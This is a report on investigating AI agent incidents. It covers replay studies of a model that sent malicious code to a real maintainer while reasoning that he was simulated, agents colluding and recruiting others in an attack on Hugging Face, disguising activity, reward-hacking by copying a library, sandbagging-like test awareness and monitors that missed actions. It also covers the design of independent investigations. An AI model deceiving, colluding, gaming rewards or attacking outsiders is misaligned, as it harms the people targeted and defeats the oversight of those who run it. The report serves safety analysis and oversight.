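Replays can show what triggers a behaviour, but developers have to look at training to find out where the tendency came from. They can use an AI classifier to search training transcripts for similar behaviour and check whether it became more common as training went on. Anthropic searched transcripts going back to its Claude 4 models and found examples of biased reasoning, but these did not become more common over training. This is evidence against the theory that training directly rewarded such reasoning, but Anthropic found no definitive root cause.

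The most direct test is ablation, in which the developer retrains a model without part of its training data and checks whether the behaviour disappears. Retraining a large model is expensive, and results from a cheaper test on a small one may not carry over. Anthropic did something like the reverse when it added more training exercises designed to teach good conduct, and biased reasoning fell on a test it had kept out of training. This is useful evidence for a remedy but weaker evidence about the cause, because a remedy can work without revealing what caused the problem.

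### The replay of the July attack

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) applied these methods to UK AISI's own incident. Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as "personas", so the obvious hypothesis was that it attacked them because it thought they were part of the exercise. If so, telling it that they weren't should have stopped the attack.

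The researchers replayed the run from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They first edited the scaffolding's summary of the earlier part of the run, making up to 16 additions that indicated or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the agent was on the real internet. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator with no internet access supplied the results of the model's actions, so nothing it did could reach anyone. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no additions to all 16, for a total of 225 per model.

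The additions did not lower the attack rate, and Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay with all 16. They did change its answers when the researchers interrupted the run to ask about the attack. After about four additions, most of its answers were that attacking would harm a real person and was outside the task. So the model could reach the right conclusion when asked, but this had no visible effect on what it did.

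Next, the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK". Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. With so few replays, the true rate could plausibly be from 3 to 31 per cent, but the ban clearly worked far better than the facts had. Operators who assume that a model will work out the limits from its situation should therefore write them down, but should not rely on written limits alone. The ban in this test appeared in a summary, and a ban in the operator's original instructions might work better.

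These results seem to conflict with Anthropic's, in which one blunt line about the public internet stopped the package upload. Timing may explain the difference. Anthropic intervened before Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, whereas UK AISI's replays began with an attack well under way. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 became much less likely to acknowledge possible harm once it had committed to a plan. If this is the explanation, a warning early in a run is more effective than the same warning later.

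To find out how the model justified its conclusion, Järviniemi and colleagues asked it directly whether the maintainer was real. They identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in its replies. A common one was that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such a file. Mythos 5 also treated dates in 2026 as a sign that its surroundings were artificial, although Anthropic released it in June 2026.

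The invalid arguments all favoured the view that the maintainer was simulated and the attack was acceptable. Mythos 5 also used them more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability is unlikely to explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", and suspect that training favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. They describe their evidence about training as fairly indirect, because they had no access to information about how Anthropic trained the model.

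Other models had similar problems. Of the seven models in the main comparison, all except Claude Opus 5.5 often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked simply whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

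### How often other models attacked

Replaying one incident can't establish how common the behaviour is, so the researchers also wrote 100 new simulated scenarios. Each gave the model a hacking exercise with a permitted target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. The researchers recorded whether the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. The eight models completed 3,100 runs in total.

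| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | What complicates the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Little; it suspected a test of its conduct in only 2% of the runs checked |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | It stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | 153 runs ended early because the model ran out of working memory |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | It stated in 24% of runs that its tool results were fabricated |
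| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Suspected a test of its conduct much more often than Mythos 5 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | As for Opus 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | As for Opus 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Usually held back because of practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's clean record is not very reassuring, because when it did not go through with an attack, it mostly cited practical difficulties in its reasoning, not harm or the limits of the task. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 gave the same kind of reason. A more capable model that reasoned this way would overcome more of these difficulties, which may be why OpenAI's models attacked more often from one version to the next.

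By contrast, Anthropic's models behaved better in tests after Mythos 5. Either Anthropic had trained the later models to behave better, or they had become better at recognising a test of their conduct and behaved carefully during it. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better training.

### Anthropic's own assessment

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on the same day as the replay study, reports that Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty".

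That is a harsher judgement than Anthropic made of its own four incidents in September, when it found no sign that Claude had tried to hide evidence or work with other agents. UK AISI had reported in August that Mythos 5 disguised its earlier activity in tests, and that one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same exercise. Later agents found and used the accounts that agent had left behind. Anthropic's September assessment did not cover this behaviour, so answering METR's third question, about deception and collusion, for Mythos 5 required both organisations' findings.

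The two organisations agree on a good deal. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but disagree on whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the newer models' conduct. Their agreement is reassuring, but less so than if the investigations had been wholly separate, because they shared transcripts and discussed findings as they worked.

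UK AISI's caution seems right. Anthropic has some evidence for better training, because its added exercises reduced biased reasoning. But Anthropic's own simulation of the package incident produced much higher rates than UK AISI's scenarios. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30 per cent. The improvement appears in both sets of tests, but a company can't report a single "attack rate" for a model that attacks in 1 per cent of runs in one simulation and 30 per cent in another.

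### Where replays can mislead

The replay study contains a similar discrepancy. Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5 often continued the July attack when they took over partway through, but almost never launched one in the new scenarios. A half-finished attack probably makes a model more likely to continue it. Anthropic warns of this effect in its own replays, which also start partway through. The replays are therefore good evidence about what can stop an attack in progress, but weaker evidence about why it started.

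The original summary contained words such as "persona" and "sim", which wrongly described real people as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues also replaced this language with neutral wording in all their experiments. Mythos 5 kept attacking anyway, so the misleading wording can't have been essential at that stage. It may still have mattered earlier in the real run, because each condensed summary would have carried the mistake into the next stretch of work.

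Models may notice that a scenario is artificial, and this can distort the result in either direction. A model may attack more freely than in ordinary use if it thinks nobody is real, or hold back if it suspects that its conduct is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main replay results because it recognised the simulation so often. Yet a model that says it is in a simulation may be wrong. OpenAI has found such awareness in 0.76 per cent of its internal traffic from ordinary use, and in July Mythos 5 called real people simulated. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when the model has dismissed the situation as fake.

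Both organisations also relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, which may leave out the real cause of an action. Answers to follow-up questions are no more reliable. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 normally acknowledged possible harm in 13 per cent of its answers, but in 27 per cent when told that the question was private. When it had admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was carrying on, it changed its answer in 56 per cent of cases and said there was no risk. An investigator should therefore give more weight to an experiment that changes the model's behaviour than to one that changes only its explanation.

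A further weakness is that AI models did much of the grading. UK AISI used Opus 5 to run the simulations and to classify the results, including Opus 5's own. People could check a random sample of each model's results to see whether the grader was more lenient with some models than with others.

### Whether the fix reaches the cause

A root cause is a condition without which the incident would not have happened, so investigators can put that question to each candidate in turn. For the July attack, the evidence supports these answers:

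| Condition | Would the attack have happened without it? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Open internet access | No | The agent could not have reached the maintainer |
| Faulty task instructions | Possibly | Agents overstepped in some runs with correct instructions |
| No explicit ban | Probably not | With a ban, 3 of 25 replays continued |
| Treating the maintainer as simulated | Probably, once under way | All replays continued after the correction |
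| No live monitor | Yes, but it might have ended sooner | UK AISI's own judgement |
| Something in Mythos 5's training | Unknown | No definitive root cause found |

UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), by 1 October it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, and could resume most of its work. The limits on internet access are the strongest of these measures because they work regardless of why the model acts as it does.

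Anthropic found in tests that monitors reviewing a model's written reasoning after a run would have missed Mythos 5's package upload, because the reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught the same behaviour. If an investigation finds motivated reasoning, the company should therefore have at least one monitor that judges the agent's actions without relying on the agent's explanation.

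UK AISI controls only the test environment, so its measures are limited to that. Only Anthropic can change the model's tendency to argue itself into an attack. Because the root cause is unknown, Anthropic has to judge whether a fix worked by how newer models behave in tests, and those models are increasingly likely to recognise that they are being tested.

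## Choosing who investigates: the company, outside researchers or a public body

Only Anthropic could search Mythos 5's training records for the cause of its attack, while UK AISI had to infer what it could from the model's behaviour. The choice of investigator therefore settles in advance much of what an investigation can find. There are broadly three arrangements:

| | The company itself | Outside researchers it invites | A public body with legal powers |
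|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Everything, including training data and staff | What the company agrees to show | What the law lets it demand |
| Expertise | Knows its own systems best | High, but few people have it | Has to hire or borrow it |
| Speed | Can start within hours | Can start once both sides agree terms | First facts in weeks, full report in a year or more |
| Independence | None | Partial, since the company need not invite them again | High, if its members have secure posts and no stake |
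| Power to publish | Publishes what it likes | Usually subject to the company's redactions | Publishes by right, apart from protected material |

A company should investigate most incidents itself. A deleted database at a web design company, for example, does not need a public inquiry. The choice is harder when an agent has harmed outsiders, or when the company's own decisions may have contributed to the incident.

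### A company investigating itself

On 30 July Anthropic described the first three of its own incidents as closer to operational failures, but six weeks later it regarded them as serious cases of misalignment. The first account was more comfortable for a company that sells the models, because a badly configured test is easier to fix than a model's tendencies.

Anthropic deserves credit for correcting itself in public. But it had already agreed to let METR examine the same incidents, so it is hard to know how far it would have gone otherwise. It found the fourth incident only because it was collecting transcripts for METR, which suggests that an outside investigation can improve a company's own work before the outside researchers have read anything.

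### The METR and Redwood review at OpenAI

OpenAI agreed terms for an outside review on 29 July, nine days after it linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the review with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

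OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from the final week. The review had seven questions. OpenAI had asked for one of them, on whether the test had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but the reviewers could describe the terms and say whether important material was missing.

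The original plan was for a single two-day visit. At that stage the reviewers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts. To test whether anything was missing, the reviewers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. Under the original plan, the published findings would have rested on the transcripts OpenAI first chose, about a fifth of the final total.

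#### What the review added

OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day. According to *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the report quoted essentially none of the models' reasoning and none of the employees'. The outside review quoted the models' reasoning, and so explained much better why so many agents took part.

Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete as instructed. Wijk and colleagues report that ExploitGym's creators estimate this is true of 30 to 40 per cent of its targets. The agents were trying to learn about the scorer because they expected it to disqualify them for cheating. As far as the reviewers could tell, OpenAI had never implemented that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without involving Hugging Face.

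Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Others acted as recruiters and pressured agents that had little of their computing budget left. A developer that assumes each agent pursues only its own score would not monitor for this behaviour. Platformer, a technology newsletter, noted that the reviewers' search found only three to six agents that briefly considered telling a person what was happening.

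The review could not explain the conduct of OpenAI's staff. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims, so no outside investigator has established why the on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June. Other companies could probably learn most from that decision.

#### How independent it was

Critics objected that no other industry would call this an independent investigation. OpenAI chose the period and approved the questions, and it could choose not to invite anyone next time. GovAI thinks the limited scope of such voluntary investigations left important questions unanswered. In Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI say that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent".

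The investigators concede part of this. METR depends on good relationships with companies, and Wijk and colleagues knew that their review might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. They write that this affected their judgement calls when drafting, editing and redacting the review, but they stand by their conclusions.

The reviewers also report limits on their evidence. They could not question the research model that made up about 95 per cent of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had cut off access to it, even for its own researchers. They therefore could not run replays like the ones UK AISI later ran. They had to use GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although Sol agents made up the other 5 per cent of the attackers. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The reviewers did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would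 have noticed if it had. Having another developer's model reread a sample would have been a useful check.

A researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain why they accepted assignments so readily. The reviewers could not pursue this lead because training was out of scope, and OpenAI redacted some of the context about how it had trained the main model.

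The critics are right that OpenAI controlled the agenda, but their case against the findings is weaker. The review contradicts OpenAI's July explanation of the motive, and the reviewers say that, apart from the redactions they mark, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers can reasonably trust the review's account of that week in July, as long as they don't treat it as an investigation of OpenAI.

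### METR at Anthropic

The agreement that Anthropic announced in September was much broader. METR was to investigate all four incidents and could ask for transcripts from outside the periods when they happened. Employees could share confidential information with METR. The agreement ran for eight weeks at first, and Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary. METR's *Updates* page listed no report on these incidents in late November, but it also omits the Hugging Face review, so a report may still have been published.

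In October Anthropic went further and gave a METR team access similar to an employee's (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team's six members received company equipment and office space (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Сизов (2026) quotes the terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

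Anthropic compared the arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place in the largest banks. The comparison is a little generous, because a bank examiner works for the regulator and the bank can't end the arrangement.

Two other METR publications show how much redaction rights can matter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on an internal Anthropic document. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much deeper access, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers. For this assessment, it had the right to redact any non-public information, which is broader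 than the categories announced in October.

METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what kind of evidence was missing. That assessment concerned the pace of research rather than an incident, but the same difficulty would arise in a report that traced an agent's behaviour to its training, because training methods are among the secrets developers most want to keep from competitors.

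### How the National Transportation Safety Board works

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes in the United States, and serious rail, road, pipeline and marine accidents. Congress made it fully separate from the Department of Transportation in 1975, because the department's regulators might have contributed to the accident under investigation. Its five members serve fixed terms, and no more than three may belong to the same political party.

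After a crash, the board sends a team that takes charge of the wreckage and the flight recorders. It can subpoena documents and testimony, and it makes the airline, the manufacturer and often the unions "parties" to the investigation. The parties lend engineers who know the aircraft, but they may not send lawyers or insurers and do not write the conclusions. The team usually publishes its first facts within about a month. A year or two later, the board adopts a probable cause and makes recommendations.

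Under the board's rules, an investigation does not determine liability, and nobody may use the board's final report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, although the factual record is available to the courts. Regulators, prosecutors and judges deal with punishment. The board can't order changes, but it makes its recommendations in public, and the transportation secretary has to answer those addressed to the department within 90 days, so the public can at least see a refusal.

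A similar board for AI could have ordered OpenAI on 20 July to preserve every log and model version. It could have questioned the on-call staff and had the locked model replayed under supervision. OpenAI's engineers would have taken part without choosing the questions, as an aircraft manufacturer's engineers do in a crash investigation.

A publicly owned investigator is not necessarily independent. UK AISI, a government body, ran the tests in which agents attacked real people and then investigated the attacks itself. It was candid about its own mistakes, but in aviation someone else would have investigated. Fixed terms do not fully protect independence either. In May 2025 the White House removed the NTSB's vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, before his term ended.

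### The Cyber Safety Review Board

In 2021 the Belfer Center at Harvard University held a workshop over several months at which more than 70 specialists discussed how to adapt the NTSB's methods for investigating aviation accidents to cybersecurity. Its organisers, Robert Knake, Adam Shostack and Tarah Wheeler, concluded that investigations by companies and their contractors were no substitute for independent ones. They also thought that fact-finding should be separate from fault-finding, and that companies were unlikely to cooperate fully with a voluntary scheme.

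President Biden ordered the creation of a Cyber Safety Review Board in May 2021, while that work was still in progress, and the Department of Homeland Security launched it in February 2022. Its 15 members came from government and the security industry. It completed three reviews:

- **Log4j (July 2022).** The board examined a flaw in a very widely used piece of free software, the one catalogued as CVE-2021-44228. It expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.
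- **Lapsus$ (August 2023).** A loose group that included teenagers had broken into well-defended companies, mostly with simple techniques.
- **Microsoft (April 2024).** Attackers linked to China had read the email of senior US officials. The board judged the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate.

The Microsoft review is the best argument for having such a board. In September 2023, Microsoft published an explanation of how the attackers probably obtained a crucial key. It admitted to the board in November that this explanation was inaccurate, but corrected the public version only in March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly. Without an outside investigator, the error might have gone uncorrected for much longer.

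But the board was a weaker version of the NTSB. It had no subpoena power, so it relied on companies to cooperate, and Congress did not act on the department's request to give it that power. The members had other full-time jobs, and some had to recuse themselves because they worked for competitors of the companies under review. The department also strongly influenced which cases the board took. Biden's order required the board to begin with the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders reached several federal agencies through a software update, but the board never produced a review of it.

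The board also had no statute to protect it. On 20 January 2025, the first day of the new administration, the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the board. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American telephone companies, and did not finish. There was still no comparable body for AI in September 2026, when Arnold and Llerena wrote that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the Hugging Face incident.

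### Proposals to make independent investigation compulsory

Arnold and Llerena want Congress to create a federal investigator that can compel documents and testimony and call on outside experts such as METR. The law would clearly define what triggers an investigation and limit each investigation to the incident itself. It would also protect certain confidential information and give one agency priority to avoid duplicate investigations.

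Priority would be useful because several authorities are already asking questions, mostly to determine who was at fault. Senator Josh Hawley gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions and hand over records, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. Several state attorneys general have also shown interest. Staff who expect their answers to reach a prosecutor will talk to their lawyers before they talk to investigators.

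GovAI recommends that reporting laws require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It points out that EU law does not require this even when a developer reports an incident.

Much depends on what counts as "sufficiently serious". On the 15-point severity scale applied earlier to the visa applications, the Hugging Face attack would score about 14 (critical). UK AISI's July incident would score only about 8 to 10 because the attack did no known damage, but outsiders learned more about a model's reasoning from its investigation than from almost any other. A threshold of 8 would include both. Near misses score low on harm by definition, so they need a separate trigger, such as an attempt that failed only by luck. Someone other than the company should be able to check the score.

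Developers fear that investigators will expose trade secrets, such as their training methods. The NTSB has a similar problem with cockpit voice recordings, which it cannot legally release. It listens to the whole recording and publishes the relevant parts of a transcript. Someone investigating an AI incident could do the same with the agent's written reasoning, and choose which extracts to publish. The public would have to take some conclusions on trust, but it already does that with METR's redacted assessment, where the company decided what to remove.

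**Security.** Every outsider with access is another target for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. The risk of theft is a good reason for investigators to work on the company's premises and equipment, as they did at OpenAI. It hardly justifies excluding them, since a developer already trusts many of its own employees with the same material.

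Examining one week of agents' activity took three people six days and $400,000 in computing. A full investigation could cost many times more, which is one reason to keep the threshold for investigating fairly high. Developers should fund investigations through a general levy, so that no company pays the investigator examining it.

The most serious objection is that **few organisations have the necessary expertise**. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. METR, one of those few organisations, now works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic. It also published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, about two weeks before Sol agents joined the attack. If the July review had asked whether testing before release should have caught the problem, METR would have been judging its own work.

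A new agency would have to recruit from the same small group and compete with the companies' salaries. It could start with a small permanent staff, borrow specialists for each case, and bar anyone from investigating a model they have evaluated. Congress would have to give even a small agency its powers, or the next administration could quickly close it.

Developers do not have to wait for a law to improve on the July terms. They can agree the following with an outside team before anything goes wrong:

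1. The investigators choose the questions and the period, and can extend both if the evidence leads elsewhere.
2. They see a list of all the records that exist and select the transcripts themselves.
3. They can run the model involved, under supervision if the company has locked it.
4. They can interview the staff who received the warnings, as well as the researchers who study the model.
5. The company can redact only in categories named beforehand, and the investigators can say whether a redaction affected their conclusions.

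## Turning findings into changes inside the organisation

An organisation can investigate an incident well and still change nothing. Researchers tried a lightweight form of review, borrowed from software development, at a British financial organisation. It helped staff identify the underlying causes of their security incidents, but the organisation did not use this knowledge to improve security. Patterson, Nurse and Franqueira (2023) describe the trial in *Learning from cyber security incidents*, a review of 30 academic studies, many of which found similar problems.

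Some researchers count any change in what an organisation knows as organisational learning, while others require the knowledge to lead to action. The second definition is more useful for incidents, so organisational learning here means a lasting change in what an organisation does. By this definition, the web design company hasn't learned if everyone there knows why its agent deleted a customer's database but the next agent gets the same password.

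### Fixing the fault and questioning the goal

In the 1970s the organisational scholars Chris Argyris and Donald Schön distinguished single-loop from double-loop learning. In single-loop learning, an organisation corrects a fault but keeps its goals and assumptions. In double-loop learning, it also questions the goals and assumptions that produced the fault. Patterson and colleagues give the example of an attacker who gets in through out-of-date software. Installing the missing update is single-loop learning, while double-loop learning also involves asking why staff could not install updates in time, which may prevent many other incidents.

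OpenAI found a comparable case when it investigated how its models had learned to cheat. In training, it asked an agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent got access to the original through a flaw in the set-up, copied it, and earned a reward for the correct answer. The single-loop response is to fix the flaw, and OpenAI has done this for the vast majority of the cheats it has observed, though some still slip through. In a double-loop response, OpenAI would ask why a correct answer earns a reward however the agent obtained it, and whether it should train on more tasks than it can check.

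Organisations need both kinds of learning. In *How integration of cyber security management and incident response enables organizational learning*, Ahmad, Desouza and colleagues compare an organisation's defences to a shield. Single-loop learning plugs the holes in the shield, while double-loop learning changes its size, shape or thickness. Plugging the holes is urgent, and a company would be negligent if it debated its goals while an agent still had the password. But once staff have plugged the hole, the pressure to do anything more falls sharply.

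### Why lessons are lost

The case studies suggest that many lessons never reach the people who could act on them. *Incident response teams* (Ahmad, Hadgkiss and Ruighaver, 2012) describes a large global financial institution that held formal reviews only after high-impact incidents. Only technical staff took part, so the causes they found were likely to be technical too. *A case analysis of information systems and security incident responses* (Ahmad, Maynard and Shanks, 2015) reports that nothing at an Australian financial organisation connected the analysis of incidents with the team responsible for security policy.

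In their later paper, Ahmad and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented carmaker. One of its research servers crashes, and the response team restores it within 24 hours. The team notices that somebody has deleted the server's logs, but the incident isn't "critical", so they write no formal report and the security managers never hear about the logs. Two years later a competitor launches a very similar car. The carmaker had probably lost its designs in the incident, which the response team had treated as an interruption to service.

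Developers of AI agents can easily make the same mistake, as OpenAI did when it repaired its package server in July and let the agents carry on. A low severity level may justify a shallow investigation, but it should not limit who can see the record. Someone who works on the model's training should read the records of even minor incidents, because an odd detail may mean more to them than to the engineer who restored the server.

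For *I don't think we're there yet*, Patterson, Nurse and Franqueira (2024) interviewed 34 security practitioners at organisations operating in the UK. They found more mature practices than earlier studies had, but also found that lessons could be lost after the review. In some organisations, the response team's responsibility ended when it issued its report, and nobody checked whether other departments carried out the actions passed to them. Banks and other regulated businesses tended to track actions more rigorously, through senior risk committees. Interest in broader improvements often fell once the emergency was over, and some changes gradually lapsed as people returned to old habits.

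The choice of lessons reflected technical considerations, but also who attended the review, which team had a budget and what the head of security had worked on before. One practitioner's advice was to "never let a good incident go to waste" when seeking money for security. Money raised this way can pay for useful work, but the work may have little to do with the incident.

Patterson and colleagues also think senior leaders often avoid questioning these reports, for fear of unsettling their teams or exposing their own part in the causes. Staff respond by proposing small actions they are sure they can complete. Everyone, including the leaders, can then report success even though nobody has examined the leaders' decisions.

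It is less clear how much organisations would benefit from better learning. None of the 30 studies in the 2023 review reported an organisation measuring how effective its improvements were. One company credited its learning practices with a large fall in incidents, but the study does not explain how this was measured. Researchers have proposed several models based on double-loop learning, but Patterson and colleagues found that most had not been tested in real organisations. *Organizational Learning in Industry 4.0* (Akram, Ahmad and Maynard, 2025) adds to these models. Removing a cause still seems likely to prevent some incidents, but managers should treat any particular learning programme as an experiment and check whether the same kinds of incident keep returning.

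### What lawyers keep out of the record

Some lessons are lost because nobody writes them down. In the United States, legal privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers from a court, and a related rule protects documents prepared for expected litigation. After a breach, companies therefore often have a lawyer hire the technical investigators, hoping to protect the investigators' work too.

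*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and others. All 23 breach lawyers said they did not always encourage investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. Many worried about recent rulings, especially one in 2020 that required the bank Capital One to hand over an investigator's report. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5 per cent of cases.

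Lawyers were particularly wary of written recommendations. If an investigator recommends nine improvements and the client makes only three, the client could look negligent if one of the other six would have prevented a later incident. Many lawyers thought oral advice was enough. The investigators disagreed because lawyers garbled technical points, staff left, and some details, such as a list of 7,000 network addresses, were impractical to read out over the telephone. Without written recommendations, IT staff also had no document to support their requests for funding.

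Several lawyers were least likely to request a report when the company's security had been very poor. The incidents that organisations could learn most from may therefore be the least documented. The interviews ended in 2022 and can't establish how common each practice is, but lawyers are still under pressure. Debevoise's *Protecting Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026) advises that courts have increasingly weakened the protection for investigators' reports, and that circulating a report widely can count against a company. But several teams can learn from a review only if it circulates fairly widely.

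A workable compromise is to write two documents. The post-incident review sets out the facts and corrective actions for the people who run the systems, and its writers should assume that a court may read it. The lawyers cover liability in a separate memo. Some lawyers interviewed by Schwarcz and colleagues already prepare separate reports for regulators. If the company rejects a recommendation, it should record why, for example that a cheaper measure achieves the same thing. This won't remove the legal risk, but a company with nothing in writing may struggle to show that it acted responsibly.

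### Running a post-incident review

The review should take place while people still remember what they were thinking, usually within a week or two of the end of the emergency. It needs the people who ran the agent, the responders, someone who understands how the model was configured, and someone from the part of the business that suffered. The chair should be from outside the team involved. For the deleted database, the review would go roughly as follows:

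1. Write a timeline of what happened and what each person knew at the time. It should include the agent's false report that the work had gone well, and the moment when somebody believed it.
2. List the contributing factors. The agent had the password to the live database, nobody had to approve its changes, nobody checked the shop afterwards, and the company made backups only once a day.
3. Record what went well. The backup worked, which is a reason to protect its budget. If the customer happened to notice the problem within minutes, the review should call that luck.
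4. Agree on corrective actions, each with an owner, a deadline and a test. A few that staff will finish are better than thirty that they won't.

Many software companies, including Google and Etsy, keep such reviews blameless. Participants assume that their colleagues acted sensibly given what they knew, and nobody is punished for admitting an honest mistake. Deliberate harm goes to a separate disciplinary process. The aim is to get people to talk candidly. An engineer who expects to lose her job won't volunteer that she skipped the approval step because it always took two hours, so the company won't learn that the step is too slow.

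It also directs attention to things the company can change. One practitioner interviewed by Patterson and colleagues had found many unpatched machines, and said this "doesn't mean you need to thrash the patching people harder". It meant that someone had to examine the whole process. Many of the practitioners claimed their organisation had a blame-free culture, but none reported having checked whether this was true. A manager could start by finding out how often staff report their own mistakes, and what happened to the last few who did.

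Critics object that a blameless review can excuse management decisions, because the report lists a deadline or a staffing cut as a "condition", as if nobody had chosen it. OpenAI's technical report follows blameless practice in not naming the on-call staff who let the test continue in June. But it has a chapter of lessons for security and another for alignment, and none for management, although executives had reportedly told worried employees that testing had to move as fast as possible. OpenAI says it is still examining the practices that shaped its response.

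The objection is a good reason to change how companies run these reviews, but not to go back to blaming engineers. The timeline should include management decisions, who made them, what those managers knew and which alternatives they rejected. The board, or someone else who does not report to those managers, should review that part. With agents, reviewers also need to avoid blaming everything on the model, which is convenient because it harms no one's career and people are unlikely to object.

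### One corrective action, written twice

A corrective action should be specific enough for a stranger to tell whether anyone has carried it out. The web design company could write the same action in these two ways:

| | Written badly | Written well |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Improve agent permissions and remind staff to be careful | Give coding agents passwords that open only test copies of customers' databases; a member of staff applies approved changes to the live ones |
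| Owner | Engineering | The head of operations |
| Deadline | As soon as possible | 30 April |
| Test | None | On 2 May, someone from another team tries the agents' passwords on all 14 live databases; the action stays open until every attempt fails |

The second version works even if an agent's behaviour does not change. It will slow some jobs down, and staff may be tempted to lend an agent their own password when a customer is waiting, so the company should repeat the test every few months. This change is still mostly single-loop learning. To go further, the company would have to ask why it accepted an agent's own report as proof that a job was finished, and decide which jobs an agent may complete without a person checking.

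### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

OpenAI's plan of August 2026 is more detailed than most public plans, but few of its items are well-written corrective actions. Under "Changes made" headings, OpenAI includes work that it "is developing" or that "will" happen. The plan gives no completion dates and names no individual owners, though OpenAI may well set both internally. OpenAI's safety advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board oversee the work.

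| Change | Immediate fault or underlying cause | Whether an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: security | Closes the agents' routes out, and drops the assumption that one barrier is enough | Only with access to the research network |
| OpenAI: monitoring | Fills the gap in coverage, and changes the rule for pausing a run | Yes, with an unannounced drill, if OpenAI permits one |
| OpenAI: alignment | Aims at the models' tendencies | Partly, by testing released models |
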